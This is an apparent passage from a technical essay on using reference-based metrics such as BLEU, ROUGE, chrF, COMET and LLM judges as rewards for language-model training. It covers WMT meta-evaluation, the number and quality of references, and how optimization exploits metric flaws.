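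Preference training has this problem too. The people in Hosking and colleagues' study penalized refusals more than any other error and gave cautious answers the lowest ratings. A reward model that learns from such people will also penalize "I don't know". LLM judges can have the same bias. Of the ten benchmarks, only WildBench offers partial credit for abstaining. It has a language model grade answers from 1 to 10, and Kalai and colleagues note that its instructions may lead the grader to score "I don't know" below a passable answer that contains invented facts. They also reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the model's stated probabilities matched how often it was right less well after reinforcement learning than before. DPO could train a model on facts it doesn't know, just as SFT does, if the model didn't write the chosen answers itself, but Gekhman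 and colleagues raise this only as a possibility and didn't test it.

Still, Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that training on preferences, including DPO, reduces some falsehoods, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. A rater comparing two answers can also choose "I don't know" over a wrong date, provided that the rater checks the date, whereas a bare match with the correct date gives neither answer credit.

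## How well do reference-based metrics agree with people?

Researchers check a metric by comparing its scores with human ratings of the same texts, which is called meta-evaluation. The translation competition WMT does this every year. In 2025, people rated the output of about 20 translation systems in each of 16 language pairs. Most raters marked the errors in a translation and then scored it on a slider from 0 ("broken") to 100 ("perfect"). Raters for two language pairs instead used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which computes the score from the marked errors, usually subtracting one point for a minor error and five for a major one. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 automatic evaluators with these ratings.

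### Ranking models and ranking answers

To measure system-level agreement, researchers average each model's scores over a test set and check whether the metric ranks the models in the same order as people do. Segment-level agreement is about single outputs, such as two translations of the same paragraph.

The traditional measure at both levels is a correlation. Pearson's $r$ captures how closely the metric's scores and the human scores follow a straight line, and Spearman's $\rho$ does the same for ranks. Pairwise accuracy (PA) is the share of pairs that the metric and the raters put in the same order. WMT now uses soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) at system level, which also takes account of how certain each ordering is. Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, write the two as averages over the set of pairs $\mathcal{P}$:

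$$\text{PA} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|} \sum_{i,j \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{sgn}(m_j - m_i) = \text{sgn}(h_j - h_i)\big]$$

$$\text{SPA} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|} \sum_{i,j \in \mathcal{P}} \big(1 - |p(h_j > h_i) - p(m_j > m_i)|\big)$$

Here $m$ is the metric's score, $h$ is the human score, and $p$ is the p-value from a test of whether system $j$ is better than system $i$. Suppose the human ratings give a p-value of 0.45 and the metric gives 0.55. The metric and the human ratings put the two systems in opposite orders, so PA gives the pair 0. SPA gives it 0.90 because neither set of scores shows a real difference between the systems.

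A metric can do well at system level and badly at segment level. In this invented example, two models answer the same four prompts:

| Prompt | People, model X | People, model Y | Metric, model X | Metric, model Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 70 | 40 | 45 |
| 2 | 60 | 50 | 30 | 36 |
| 3 | 90 | 80 | 50 | 54 |
| 4 | 70 | 40 | 60 | 25 |
| Average | 75 | 60 | 45 | 40 |

The metric ranks the models correctly, by 45 to 40. But it orders the answers correctly only on prompt 4, where the margin outweighs those on the other three prompts combined.

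Suppose a single policy wrote both answers to each prompt, and GRPO trains it with this metric as the reward. GRPO rescales the scores within each prompt, so the big margin on prompt 4 counts no more than the small ones, and three of the four updates push the policy toward the answer people like less.

Averaging also hides random error. Suppose one model's answers are always 2 points better than another's, and the metric's error in measuring that difference on one prompt has a standard deviation of 15 points. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the metric scores the better answer higher on a single prompt 55% of the time. Over 500 prompts, the error in the average shrinks to $15/\sqrt{500} \approx 0.67$ points, and the better model gets the higher average 99.9% of the time. A systematic error, such as extra credit for long answers, doesn't shrink with averaging.

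### ROUGE as a reward

Before 2019, several groups had trained summarization models with ROUGE as the reward. ROUGE ranks summarization systems well, but Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) showed in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* that it is much worse at ranking different summaries of the same article. They used existing ratings of five summaries for each of 500 news articles. Four were by models and one was by a person, and five crowdworkers had rated each summary from −1 to 1.

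A reward has to separate the best outputs from the mediocre ones, so Böhm and colleagues also counted how many of the summaries each metric identified as good were good according to people. A summary counted as good if its average rating was at least 0.5 and it ranked in the top two of its set of five.

| Score | Spearman's ρ | Pearson's r | Share of its "good" summaries that people rated good |
|---|---|---|---|
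| ROUGE-1 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 39% |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 41% |
| ROUGE-L | 0.27 | 0.30 | 39% |
| BLEU-4 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 41% |
| Similarity of BERT vectors | 0.31 | 0.34 | 44% |
| Reward learned from ratings | 0.51 | 0.53 | 56% |

The last row shows a small network that Böhm and colleagues trained on the ratings. It uses BERT to encode the article and the summary, without a reference, and learns from pairs of summaries with the same loss as today's reward models. Training the network to predict the ratings directly worked slightly less well, with a Spearman correlation of 0.49. The pretrained encoder mattered more. When older word vectors and a convolutional network replaced BERT, the correlation fell to 0.32, about the level of BLEU.

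Böhm and colleagues then changed the reward used to train the sentence-selecting part of an existing summarization system. With ROUGE-L as the reward, the summaries had a ROUGE-1 score of 40.9 and an average human rating of 1.75 out of 3. With the learned reward, ROUGE-1 fell to 39.2 and the human rating rose to 2.20. Raters scored the learned-reward summary higher for 75% of the articles and the ROUGE summary higher for 15%. Six of the ROUGE summaries contained repetition, compared with two of the learned-reward summaries. The difference in ratings was statistically significant, but the test used only 20 articles and three raters.

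A second test compared three systems that copy whole sentences from the article. Five people rated the systems' summaries of 30 articles. The system with the learned reward averaged 2.52, ahead of two ROUGE-trained systems at 2.27 and 1.66. The lowest-rated system had the highest ROUGE score. This comparison is less controlled because the three systems also differ in design, and the learned-reward system got a small bonus for choosing an article's opening sentences.

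Each of these correlations was measured for one metric, on one kind of text, written by models from one period. Stiennon and colleagues found that as their models improved, ROUGE agreed less with raters, while Chang and colleagues found that BLEU matched human choices between chat answers 74.2% of the time.

### Outliers and small differences

A single bad system can inflate a system-level correlation. Lavie and colleagues, citing a 2020 paper by Mathur and others, warn that outliers can unduly influence Pearson's $r$. Suppose that people give four competent systems scores of 80, 82, 84 and 86, and a metric gives them 34, 32, 33 and 31. The correlation is −0.8. Add a broken system that gets 40 from people and 10 from the metric, and the correlation jumps to 0.98. The metric still ranks the four good systems almost backwards, but both people and the metric score the broken one far lower, and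 that gap dominates the calculation.

Pairwise accuracy is less sensitive to this, since the size of a gap doesn't matter. It still rises in the example, from one correct pair in six to five in ten, so it also depends on which systems are in the test.

People may also fail to notice small gains in a metric. Lavie and colleagues tested whether human ratings differed significantly between each pair of translation systems. They then fitted a curve that gives the probability of such a difference for any gap in the metric's scores. For BLEU, on its usual scale of 0 to 100, the probability reached 80% at a gap of 3.0 points. But a gap of 0.87 points was enough for 80% confidence that the difference in BLEU itself was statistically significant. A statistically significant gain of 1 BLEU point may therefore be too small for raters to notice.

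The threshold also varies a lot between language pairs. In the 2024 competition it was 1.4 points for Japanese to Chinese, 5.4 for English to German and 11 for English to Spanish, while a common rule of thumb is 2 points. The Spanish figure is unreliable because the curve predicted poorly for some systems left out of the fit. These thresholds apply to averages over a test set, not to the single answers that GRPO compares.

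### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

In 2025 the best evaluators at system level were mostly language models, and the best at segment level were older metrics that compare the translation with a reference. These are the averages over the 14 language pairs that had references:

| Evaluator | Reads the reference? | System level (SPA) | Segment level (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | no | 0.849 | 0.489 |
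| Claude 4 | no | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | yes | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | yes | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | yes | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| COMET-22 | yes | 0.709 | 0.539 |

ChrF counts shared sequences of characters instead of words, and YiSi-1 compares word vectors, much as BERTScore does. Their lead over COMET was surprising. Shayegh and colleagues cite the 2022 competition's findings to support the view that overlap metrics can't measure the quality of modern translation systems, and learned metrics had also beaten them in 2024. Lavie and colleagues don't have a firm explanation. They had deliberately chosen difficult source texts with long paragraphs, and the test had more varied languages and fewer segments per language pair than before. Replacing SPA with ordinary pairwise accuracy made almost no difference to the system-level ranking.

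At the segment level, even the best metrics scored about 0.56, not far above the 0.40 or so expected from ordering the translations at random. That baseline can be estimated from one evaluator in the test that saw only the source text, and so gave every translation of a paragraph the same score. The segment-level measure counts a tie as correct when the human scores are tied too. This evaluator scored 0.193, which implies that about 19% of the pairs were tied in the human scores. Random ordering would get half of the remaining pairs right, for a score of about 0.40.

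Claude 4 ranked whole systems very well but scored below random ordering at segment level, plausibly because of ties. If a language model gives many translations the same round number, each tied pair counts as an error wherever people saw a difference. Whether the errors are ties or reversed rankings matters for training, because in GRPO a tie produces no update, while a reversed ranking produces a harmful one.

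The results from October 2026 fit this explanation. *Hy-MT3* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a report on Tencent's translation models, reproduces the main scores for eight language pairs. The new segment-level measure takes pairs of translations of the same text and correlates the difference in their metric scores with the difference in their human scores. Unlike accuracy, it doesn't count each tie as a complete miss.

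| Evaluator | Reads the reference? | System level (SPA) | Segment level (correlation of differences) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | no | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | no | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| chrF | yes | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| spBLEU | yes | 0.885 | 0.566 |
| COMET-22 | yes | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| BERTScore | yes | 0.858 | 0.496 |

Language models now lead at both levels. chrF is only 0.034 behind Gemini at system level but 0.135 behind at segment level, so a developer who looked only at the system-level scores would underestimate how much worse chrF might be as a reward. However, an evaluator built on the older Llama 3.3 70B reached 0.510 at segment level, below chrF. (SpBLEU is BLEU computed on pieces of words.)

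The change since 2025 has other possible causes. The 2026 models are newer, and the raters worked differently. WMT (2026) describes a setup in which they saw three translations at once. In 2025 professional translators wrote the references from scratch, but for 2026 the organizers planned to use machine translations that people had corrected or a program had selected. Weaker references would hurt chrF but not affect Gemini.

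### How much do people agree with each other?

A person might not score much higher than 0.6 at the segment level. Zheng, Li and colleagues had ten annotators, all with a background in English, rate 651 translations between Chinese and English. Their scores for the same translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points out of 100. Translation experts then revised the ten sets of scores and averaged them to make a standard. The average annotator put two translations of the same text in the same order as this standard only 54.7% of the time. Tencent's evaluator, which prompts language models to list errors, reached 59.9% and beat seven of the ten annotators. Tencent was testing its own product, but the standard was built from the annotators' scores, which should have favored the annotators.

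How well a metric agrees with people also depends on the subject matter, and this can hide the metric's weaknesses. Developers train and tune most metrics on WMT data, much of it news. In *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues (2026) tested metrics on news and on two technical fields that were new to the metrics. Earlier comparisons had often changed the translation systems or the annotators along with the subject, so Schmidt and colleagues had the same people mark errors in the output of the same six systems within each of three language pairs, for 18,800 annotations in all.

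At first the metrics seemed to perform well in the new fields, with segment-level agreement of up to 0.69, but most of that robustness disappeared once Schmidt and colleagues accounted for variation among the annotators. On texts about chemistry, the metrics reached 0.78 to 0.83, compared with 0.96 for people. Schmidt and colleagues recommend always comparing how well a metric agrees with people to how well people agree with each other. A metric's agreement of 0.69 would be close to the best possible if annotators agree at 0.70, but far below it if they agree at 0.90. They also found that averaging several people's annotations raised human agreement by up to 0.11, so a test against one rater per text partly measures the noise in that rater's judgments.

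This matters for developers who want to use a metric outside the field where researchers validated it. A medical chatbot's answers about drug interactions probably differ from WMT's news texts at least as much as chemistry texts do, so good agreement with people on news is weak evidence that a metric will agree with them on those answers.

### Ratings that favor meaning over style

Even a reliable human standard may weight some qualities more than others. Translation researchers distinguish adequacy (how well a translation conveys the meaning of the source) from fluency (how grammatical and natural it is). Shayegh and colleagues split the MQM penalties from the 2023 and 2024 competitions into these two parts and ranked the translation systems by each. The two rankings differed on the order of 26% to 33% of system pairs.

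The total penalty is roughly the sum of the adequacy and fluency penalties, so the one that varies more between systems has more influence on the ranking. The variance was 0.36 for adequacy and 0.12 for fluency. As a result, the overall ranking matched the adequacy ranking on 96% of pairs and the fluency ranking on 76%. Suppose system X has an average penalty of 2.0 for adequacy and 1.5 for fluency, while Y has 3.0 and 1.0. X ranks first because its total penalty is 3.5 and Y's is 4.0. A metric that measured fluency perfectly would rank Y first, and the meta-evaluation would count that as a mistake.

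Some of this imbalance comes from the raters and the scoring scheme, which may treat errors of meaning as more serious. The rest comes from the choice of systems. Shayegh and colleagues showed this by building artificial systems that differed mainly in fluency. The human penalties for individual translations stayed the same, but the overall ranking now matched fluency on 82% of pairs and adequacy on only 62%. The metric that looks best therefore depends partly on which systems are compared.

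Developers use these rankings to choose metrics, and they train learned metrics on the same kind of ratings. Shayegh and colleagues found that current metrics generally favor adequacy, and they warn that the bias can pass from the meta-evaluation to the metrics and on to the translation systems. For some uses this is the right bias. A metric should penalize leaving out the "not" in "do not take ibuprofen with warfarin" more than an awkward phrase, because the omission reverses the meaning. But a developer who also wants natural prose can't assume that the top-ranked metric will reward it.

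### From agreement to training

A metric can be useful for evaluation even if it agrees poorly with people. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) combines metric scores for many outputs with human ratings for a few. Suppose model X scores 5 points higher than Y on a metric over 10,000 prompts. On 100 other prompts that people have also rated, X leads by 4 points on the metric and by 2 in the human ratings. The simplest version of the method corrects the estimate to $5 + (2 - 4) = 3$ points. When unrated outputs are plentiful, the method reduces the number of human ratings needed by a fraction of about $r^2$, where $r$ is the correlation between the metric's score differences and the human ones, so a correlation of 0.5 saves about 25% of the ratings.

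Squaring the correlation removes its sign, so a metric with a correlation of −0.5 saves as much as one with a correlation of 0.5. The human ratings show that the metric tends to score worse outputs higher, which makes it possible to correct for this. If a developer used that metric as a reward without the correction, training would make the model worse.

If a metric correlates positively with quality, the early steps of training on it should improve answers on average. If the relation is also roughly linear, answers that score two standard deviations above the mean on the metric will be about $2r$ standard deviations above the mean in quality, where $r$ is the correlation. Böhm and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.30 for ROUGE-1, which gives a quality gain of about 0.6 standard deviations. For their learned reward, the gain is about 1.1.

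This prediction applies only to answers like those that people rated, but training moves the policy toward whatever earns a high score. An average agreement rate can also hide failures that are rare in the test set but that a policy could learn to repeat. In the 2025 competition, some systems wrote in the wrong language, dialect or script, such as using the Latin alphabet for Serbian when the task called for Cyrillic. The organizers' automatic filter let them through to the human evaluation. Lavie and colleagues tested how well each evaluator picked out the translations that people had scored below 10 out of 100. For Serbian, a second human rater achieved an F1 of 86%, Claude 4 73%, COMET-22 42% and BLEU 18%, even with the best possible cutoff for each.

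Some direct evidence also suggests that optimizing for a metric weakens its agreement with people. Developers had tuned some of the 2025 translation systems on automatic metrics. When Lavie and colleagues left out every system that might have been tuned this way, COMET-22's system-level agreement with people rose from 0.709 to 0.770. The agreement of chrF, which few developers now optimize, barely changed, from 0.789 to 0.786. This wasn't a controlled experiment, since removing systems also changes which comparisons remain, but variants of COMET were among the evaluators that improved most. Lavie and colleagues advise against evaluating a translation system with any metric used in its training.

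## How much do the number, quality and variety of references matter?

When somebody calls an emergency line to report a break-in, the operator can ask when it happened, ask whether anyone is hurt, or send help straight away. Gupta, Mehri and colleagues (2019) use this example in *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* to show the problem with testing against one reference per prompt. Their reference is a question about when the break-in happened, so an overlap metric gives no credit to an operator who promises to send someone.

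Suppose the good answers to a prompt fall into ten equally likely kinds, and a metric credits an answer only if it has a reference of the same kind. With one reference, the metric credits 10% of good answers, and with five references of different kinds, it credits 50%. If five people each write a reference independently, some of them will probably write the same kind. The chance that none of them writes a given kind is $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$, so the metric credits 41% of good answers on average. Raising that average to 90% would take 22 writers.

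An evaluation can still be useful when references are missing, because this lowers every model's average score. Missing references do more harm in training, because if the policy writes four good answers and only one matches the reference, GRPO makes the other three less probable.

### A mix or a single answer

SFT and a matching reward respond differently to this variety. Say that across many similar prompts the references give answer A 40% of the time, B 30% and C 30%, and nothing in the prompt tells the model which to expect. SFT minimizes

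$$-(0.4 \log p_A + 0.3 \log p_B + 0.3 \log p_C)$$

where $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_C$ are the policy's probabilities. The minimum is at 40/30/30, the same mix as in the references. Dropping C altogether would make the loss infinite.

If a match scores 1 and anything else 0, the expected reward is

$$0.4\,p_A + 0.3\,p_B + 0.3\,p_C$$

A policy that copies the references' mix of answers scores 0.34 on average, while one that always answers A scores 0.40. Moving probability from B or C to A always raises the average score, so the best policy never answers B or C, even though they make up 60% of the references.

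A KL penalty softens this. The best policy then multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the answer's expected reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. From the 40/30/30 starting mix, A rises to 64% with $\beta = 0.1$ and to 99% with $\beta = 0.02$.

Using several references for the same prompt can remove the pressure toward a single answer, depending on how the metric combines them. If A, B and C are all listed and the score is the maximum over the references, each answer scores 1 and training doesn't favor A. If the score is the average over ten references in the original proportions, A again gets the highest score, 0.4.

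Preference rewards also push toward a single answer, because a policy that maximizes a reward model's score ends up giving whichever answer scores highest. Reference-matching rewards differ in which answer they favor. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) combines pairwise preferences with a bonus for variety within each group of answers. In role-playing tasks, this kept the policy's entropy (how widely it spreads its probability) higher than GRPO did and slowed the collapse toward a single answer.

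### The most central answer

An overlap metric gives partial credit, so the winner is the answer that is most similar, on average, to everything the reference's writer might have written:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y}\ \mathbb{E}_{y^* \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\big[R(y, y^*)\big]$$

Gupta and colleagues list five good replies in their emergency call example. The table shows each reply's average unigram F1 against all five, including itself, with the five treated as equally likely references. It also includes a sixth reply that is not one of the references.

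| Reply | Average unigram F1 |
|---|---|
| when was anything stolen (invented) | 0.27 |
| when was this break-in | 0.26 |
| was anything stolen | 0.26 |
| is anyone hurt or injured | 0.23 |
| is the perpetrator still inside the house | 0.23 |
| I will send someone right away | 0.20 |

The top-ranked reply is a slightly odd blend of two questions. The reply about sending help ranks last because it has no words in common with the others.

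Translation researchers sometimes look for the central answer on purpose, using a procedure called minimum Bayes risk decoding. It samples many translations from a model and keeps the one most similar to the rest. Freitag, Mathur and colleagues (2023), in *Results of WMT23 Metrics Shared Task*, compared this procedure, using BLEU and 100 samples per sentence, with greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step. In human evaluation, where lower penalties are better, the central translation was worse into German (10.8 against 9.5) and slightly better from Hebrew (3.7 against 3.8) and Chinese (6.4 against 6.6). A central answer is therefore not necessarily a bad one, but a model that always gives it stops giving the others.

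Image-captioning researchers measured this loss of variety before today's language models existed, in models trained with CIDEr, a metric that compares a caption with several human ones. *Describing like humans* (2019) combined the CIDEr reward with the SFT loss in different proportions. More weight on CIDEr made the captions more accurate but less varied, and some of the ten captions sampled for an image became identical. *Analysis of diversity-accuracy tradeoff in image captioning* (2020) found that changing the sampling settings afterwards couldn't undo this loss. *Towards Diverse and Accurate Image Captions via Reinforcing Determinantal Point Process* (2019) rewarded variety directly, which also raised the CIDEr score of the best single caption to 1.222, from 1.114 for a standard CIDEr-trained model. Human captions were still much better on accuracy and variety combined.

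Newer models don't inevitably lose variety. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) describes a method called RLVRR, which checks answers for elements of content and style taken from a reference. Its developers tested for lost variety by sampling five answers per prompt and computing Self-BLEU, which measures how much each answer overlaps with the others. Lower scores mean more variety. The model scored 23.7 before this training, 24.0 after RLVRR and 23.9 after training with a reward model instead. The paper describes RLVRR's result as an improvement in diversity, but the scores are essentially the same.

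Self-BLEU is also a doubtful measure of variety, because answers can share few words and still make the same point. Gupta and colleagues asked people to rate how much the appropriate replies in a set differed in meaning, and people gave slightly lower ratings to the sets that scored as more varied on Self-BLEU (a correlation of −0.15 for the bigram version).

### Adding references

Gupta and colleagues tested whether more references help. They had crowdworkers write four more replies at each of 6,740 points in 1,000 conversations from the DailyDialog test set. For 100 of these points, other workers rated five replies, four from models and one from a person. The table shows the Spearman correlation between these ratings and the scores from three metrics.

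| Metric | One reference | Five references |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| METEOR | 0.11 | 0.22 |

With one reference, BLEU-2, which matches sequences of at most two words, was almost unrelated to quality. Over the full test set, it also scored the human replies at 0.051, below three of the four models. With several references, the human replies' score rose to 0.164, above the best model's 0.106.

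The correlation rose steeply over the first three to five references and leveled off at about eight. These models are from before 2019 and the replies are one or two sentences long, so an essay or a page of advice may need more references. The right number also depends on the prompt. As Gupta and colleagues point out, "Would you like to dance?" has fewer good replies than "What did you do yesterday?" Even with five references, the correlation is only about 0.2, which is weak for a reward.

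More references help little if they are all alike. Translators tend to follow the word order and sentence structure of the source, which produces a slightly foreign style called translationese. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, suspected that systems that translate this way score higher against references in the same style. They asked linguists to paraphrase the German references from the 2019 WMT competition. The linguists changed little in a first trial, so the researchers then asked them to change as much as possible while keeping the meaning.

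With the original references, BLEU's ranking of the 22 competing systems had a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.72 with the human ranking (the share of system pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders). With the paraphrases, $\tau$ rose to 0.79. Combining the originals, a second professional translation and paraphrases of both gave 0.75, worse than one set of paraphrases alone. Most of the text that matched the paraphrases also matched the ordinary translations, so the ordinary translations still accounted for most of the matches.

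Part of the gain comes from which sequences match. The best system's most frequent four-token match with the original references was the German for ", he said.", which matched 28 times. Its top matches with the paraphrases were specific phrases such as "Wheeling, West Virginia", which matched three times.

A second test used three systems, two of which produced more natural German because they were trained on extra German text. People preferred these two, but BLEU with the original references gave the highest score to the system without this training.

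| System | Human rating | BLEU, original references | BLEU, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on translated text only | 84.5 | 39.4 | 12.5 |
| With automatic post-editing | 86.1 | 34.6 | 12.7 |
| With back-translation | 87.8 | 37.9 | 12.9 |

A developer who relied on the original references would have rejected both improvements. The paraphrases rank the systems correctly, but only 0.4 points separate the best from the worst. The low scores could also cause trouble in training, because many individual sentences probably have no four-word match and would score zero without smoothing.

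### Is the best translation the best reference?

Bad references clearly make metrics worse. In the 2023 WMT competition, professional raters gave the Chinese-to-English human reference a penalty of 4.83, compared with 2.10 for the best system, which put the reference 12th among 16 translations. Freitag and colleagues built a replacement by choosing the available translation with the lowest penalty for each segment, which brought the average penalty down to 0.66. Every reference-based metric then agreed better with human ratings, both on whole systems and on single segments. For English to German, where the human reference was already better than every system, the same procedure made almost no difference at segment level.

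The size of the Chinese-to-English gain is hard to interpret, because the same human ratings were used to choose the references and to test the metrics. If a system's translation of a segment had the fewest errors, it became the reference, and a metric gave it a perfect score. Freitag and colleagues warn about cherry-picking. This method is also impractical for ordinary use, since people have to rate all the translations first.

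Once references reach a decent standard, their quality matters less than one might expect. *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics* (Zouhar and Bojar, 2024) compares four human translations of the same English news texts into Czech. Two came from standard agencies, one from a high-quality agency and one from translation scholars who aimed for the best possible text. The table gives the average segment-level $\tau$ over six metrics.

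| Reference | Average τ |
|---|---|
| Standard agency 1 | 0.129 |
| Standard agency 2 | 0.141 |
| High-quality agency | 0.154 |
| Translation scholars | 0.147 |
| Average score over all four | 0.166 |

The scholars' translation was the most expensive but not the most useful. The scholars often restructured sentences to sound natural in Czech, which left fewer words and phrases for a metric to match. Such choices can change a score greatly. For one headline in the data, about three Scottish students named among Europe's best, Zouhar and Bojar scored the same machine translation against 13 good references. Its BLEU score ranged from 10 to 100, and the lowest score came from the best human translation. Its score on an early version of COMET ranged from 78 to 131.

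This seems to conflict with the 2020 result, in which natural paraphrases made better references. One possible reason is that Freitag, Grangier and Caswell ranked whole systems, so the few matches per sentence added up over 1,997 sentences. Zouhar and Bojar ranked translations of single sentences, where so few matches are mostly noise. Rewards also apply to single answers, so the Czech result is probably the closer guide for training, although it comes from a small data set in one language pair.

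Adding references helped up to about seven per sentence. Zouhar and Bojar also asked how to spend a fixed budget, assuming that the scholars cost three times as much as a standard agency and the high-quality agency twice as much. On a small budget, buying better references for some sentences worked better than buying a second cheap one for every sentence. With a larger budget, several references per sentence became worthwhile. Even bilingual amateurs could improve references by editing them, raising the weakest set's $\tau$ by 0.019.

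### Variants from a language model

A language model can supply extra references much more cheaply. Tang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Metrics Are Guilty*, had GPT-3.5 rewrite each reference in ten ways, following instructions such as changing the order, the structure or the level of formality. They scored each translation against the original and all ten variants and kept the maximum. These are the segment-level correlations for Chinese to English, multiplied by 100:

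| Metric | One reference | With ten variants | Mean instead of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 14.5 | 19.4 | 16.6 |
| chrF | 14.7 | 19.1 | 10.5 |
| BERTScore | 31.6 | 34.2 | 32.2 |
| COMET | 35.6 | 36.8 | 33.9 |

The overlap metrics gained most, as one would expect, because the neural metrics already recognize many paraphrases. Varied instructions also worked better than asking for a paraphrase ten times, which brought BLEU to only 17.6. Averaging scores across references made chrF and COMET worse than using a single reference. Zouhar and Bojar found hardly any difference between the mean and the maximum, perhaps because all their references were ordinary human translations, while some of GPT-3.5's variants had a deliberately different tone or tense. Gains for neural metrics flattened out, and Tang and colleagues suggest that more than 20 references are unlikely to be worth the cost.

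When Tang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 check the variants, it accepted 94.6% as having the same meaning as the original. Removing the rest barely changed the correlations, since a translation seldom matches a faulty variant. But if each variant independently has a 5.4% chance of being faulty, 43% of prompts with ten variants have at least one faulty one ($1 - 0.946^{10}$). A policy trained on the highest score across references would get the full reward for reproducing a faulty variant. Tang and colleagues warn that rewriting may fail in specialized fields such as biomedicine. Dropping the "not" from the warfarin advice would be one such failure.

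Rewriting a reference also adds no new content. Ten versions of "when was this break-in" still cover only one kind of reply. This limitation matters little in translation, where the source text fixes the meaning, but it matters a great deal when someone asks for advice or a story.

### Rewarding distance from the reference

These experiments changed the references used for grading, and none of them trained a model on the result. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DARL*, did train one, and they looked for variety without collecting more references. Their method builds on RLPR, which rewards a model for reasoning that makes the reference answer more probable. The model writes some reasoning $z$ and then an answer $y$. The score $r(y^*)$ is the average probability of the reference's tokens after that reasoning, and $r(y)$ is the same for the model's own answer. DARL adds a small bonus when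 the model's answer is somewhat less probable than the reference:

$$\bar{r} = \alpha\, r(y^*) + \beta\, \Delta r \cdot \mathbb{1}\Big[\Delta r \le \frac{r(y^*)}{\gamma}\Big], \qquad \Delta r = \max\big(r(y^*) - r(y),\, 0\big)$$

The default settings are $\alpha = 0.99$, $\beta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 10$. If the reference has a score of 0.80, the bonus grows as the score of the model's own answer falls to 0.72, then disappears below that. The allowed gap between the two scores widens as the model becomes more confident in the reference. Huang and colleagues argue that if the same chain of reasoning makes both answers similarly probable, both are likely to be correct.

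That assumption can fail. Suppose the model gives every word in "do not take ibuprofen with warfarin" a probability of 1 except the second, where it gives "not" 0.50 and "take" 0.45. The average probability is 0.92 for the reference and 0.89 for "do take ibuprofen with warfarin". The gap of 0.03 is well within the limit of 0.09, so the dangerous answer gets a bonus that an exact copy of the reference does not. The bonus is tiny, but GRPO magnifies small differences when the rewards in a group are otherwise equal.

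On average, DARL still helped. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with it averaged 46.5 on seven tests of logic, coding and writing, compared with 37.0 for RLPR. On six reasoning tests, it averaged 51.3, compared with 50.0. The bonus accounts for only part of the gap on the first seven tests. On three of them, RLPR averaged 52.8, DARL without the bonus 59.2, and DARL with the bonus 62.6. On the writing test, the bonus raised the score from 67.5 to 70.9, while Qwen's own instruction-tuned model scored 80.7.

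Huang and colleagues also found that DARL made reworded versions of the reference more probable than RLPR did. This is evidence of more varied wording, but they didn't test whether the model gives more kinds of answer.

### References written by a model

A strong model can also write the references from scratch, which is cheap and fast and keeps the style consistent across prompts. But the range of answers the model tends to write limits what training can reward. If it writes only two of the ten kinds of good answer, its references cover at most 20% of those kinds, whether we sample five or fifty.

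When a single model writes the references, its errors are probably easier to learn than those of human writers. Human writers make different mistakes, which partly cancel out over a large data set, but a single model may make the same mistake whenever a certain topic comes up. A policy can learn that pattern through SFT or earn the maximum reward for reproducing it.

Machine-made references are a familiar problem in evaluation. The weakest of Zouhar and Bojar's four reference sets consisted largely of edited output from one of the systems being tested. Freitag, Mathur and colleagues note that any practical way of making synthetic references must avoid favoring systems similar to those that produced them. Metrics can learn to compensate to some extent. Vamvas, Domhan and colleagues (2023) found in *Trained MT Metrics Learn to Cope with Machine-translated References* that a version of the metric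 Prism further trained on human ratings was more robust to machine-translated references than the original.

Less varied references make the training reward less noisy. When human references are split 40/30/30 among answers A, B and C, a policy that always answers A earns an average of only 0.40, because on 60% of prompts it gets no credit for a good answer. If a model writes all the references and always chooses A, the same policy earns 1.0 on every prompt. But B and C then disappear from the training data, so SFT no longer teaches them either.

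## What happens when a model is trained to maximize word overlap?

Suppose a model gives an ordinary answer 999 times out of 1,000. The remaining answer is worthless, but a flaw in the metric gives it the highest possible score.

Researchers who check this metric on random pairs of answers will hardly notice the flaw. Only about 0.2% of pairs contain a worthless answer, so a metric that agrees with people on 70% of ordinary pairs agrees with them on 69.9% of all pairs. A sample of 500 random answers has a 61% chance of containing no worthless answers.

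Now a developer uses the same metric for best-of-$N$ selection. The metric picks a worthless answer whenever the $N$ candidates include one, which happens with probability

$$1 - 0.999^N$$

This is about 1% for $N = 10$, 10% for $N = 100$ and 63% for $N = 1{,}000$. The metric is the same in every case. Random pairs test how it scores typical answers, but selection keeps only the highest-scoring answers, and the flaw determines which ones those are.

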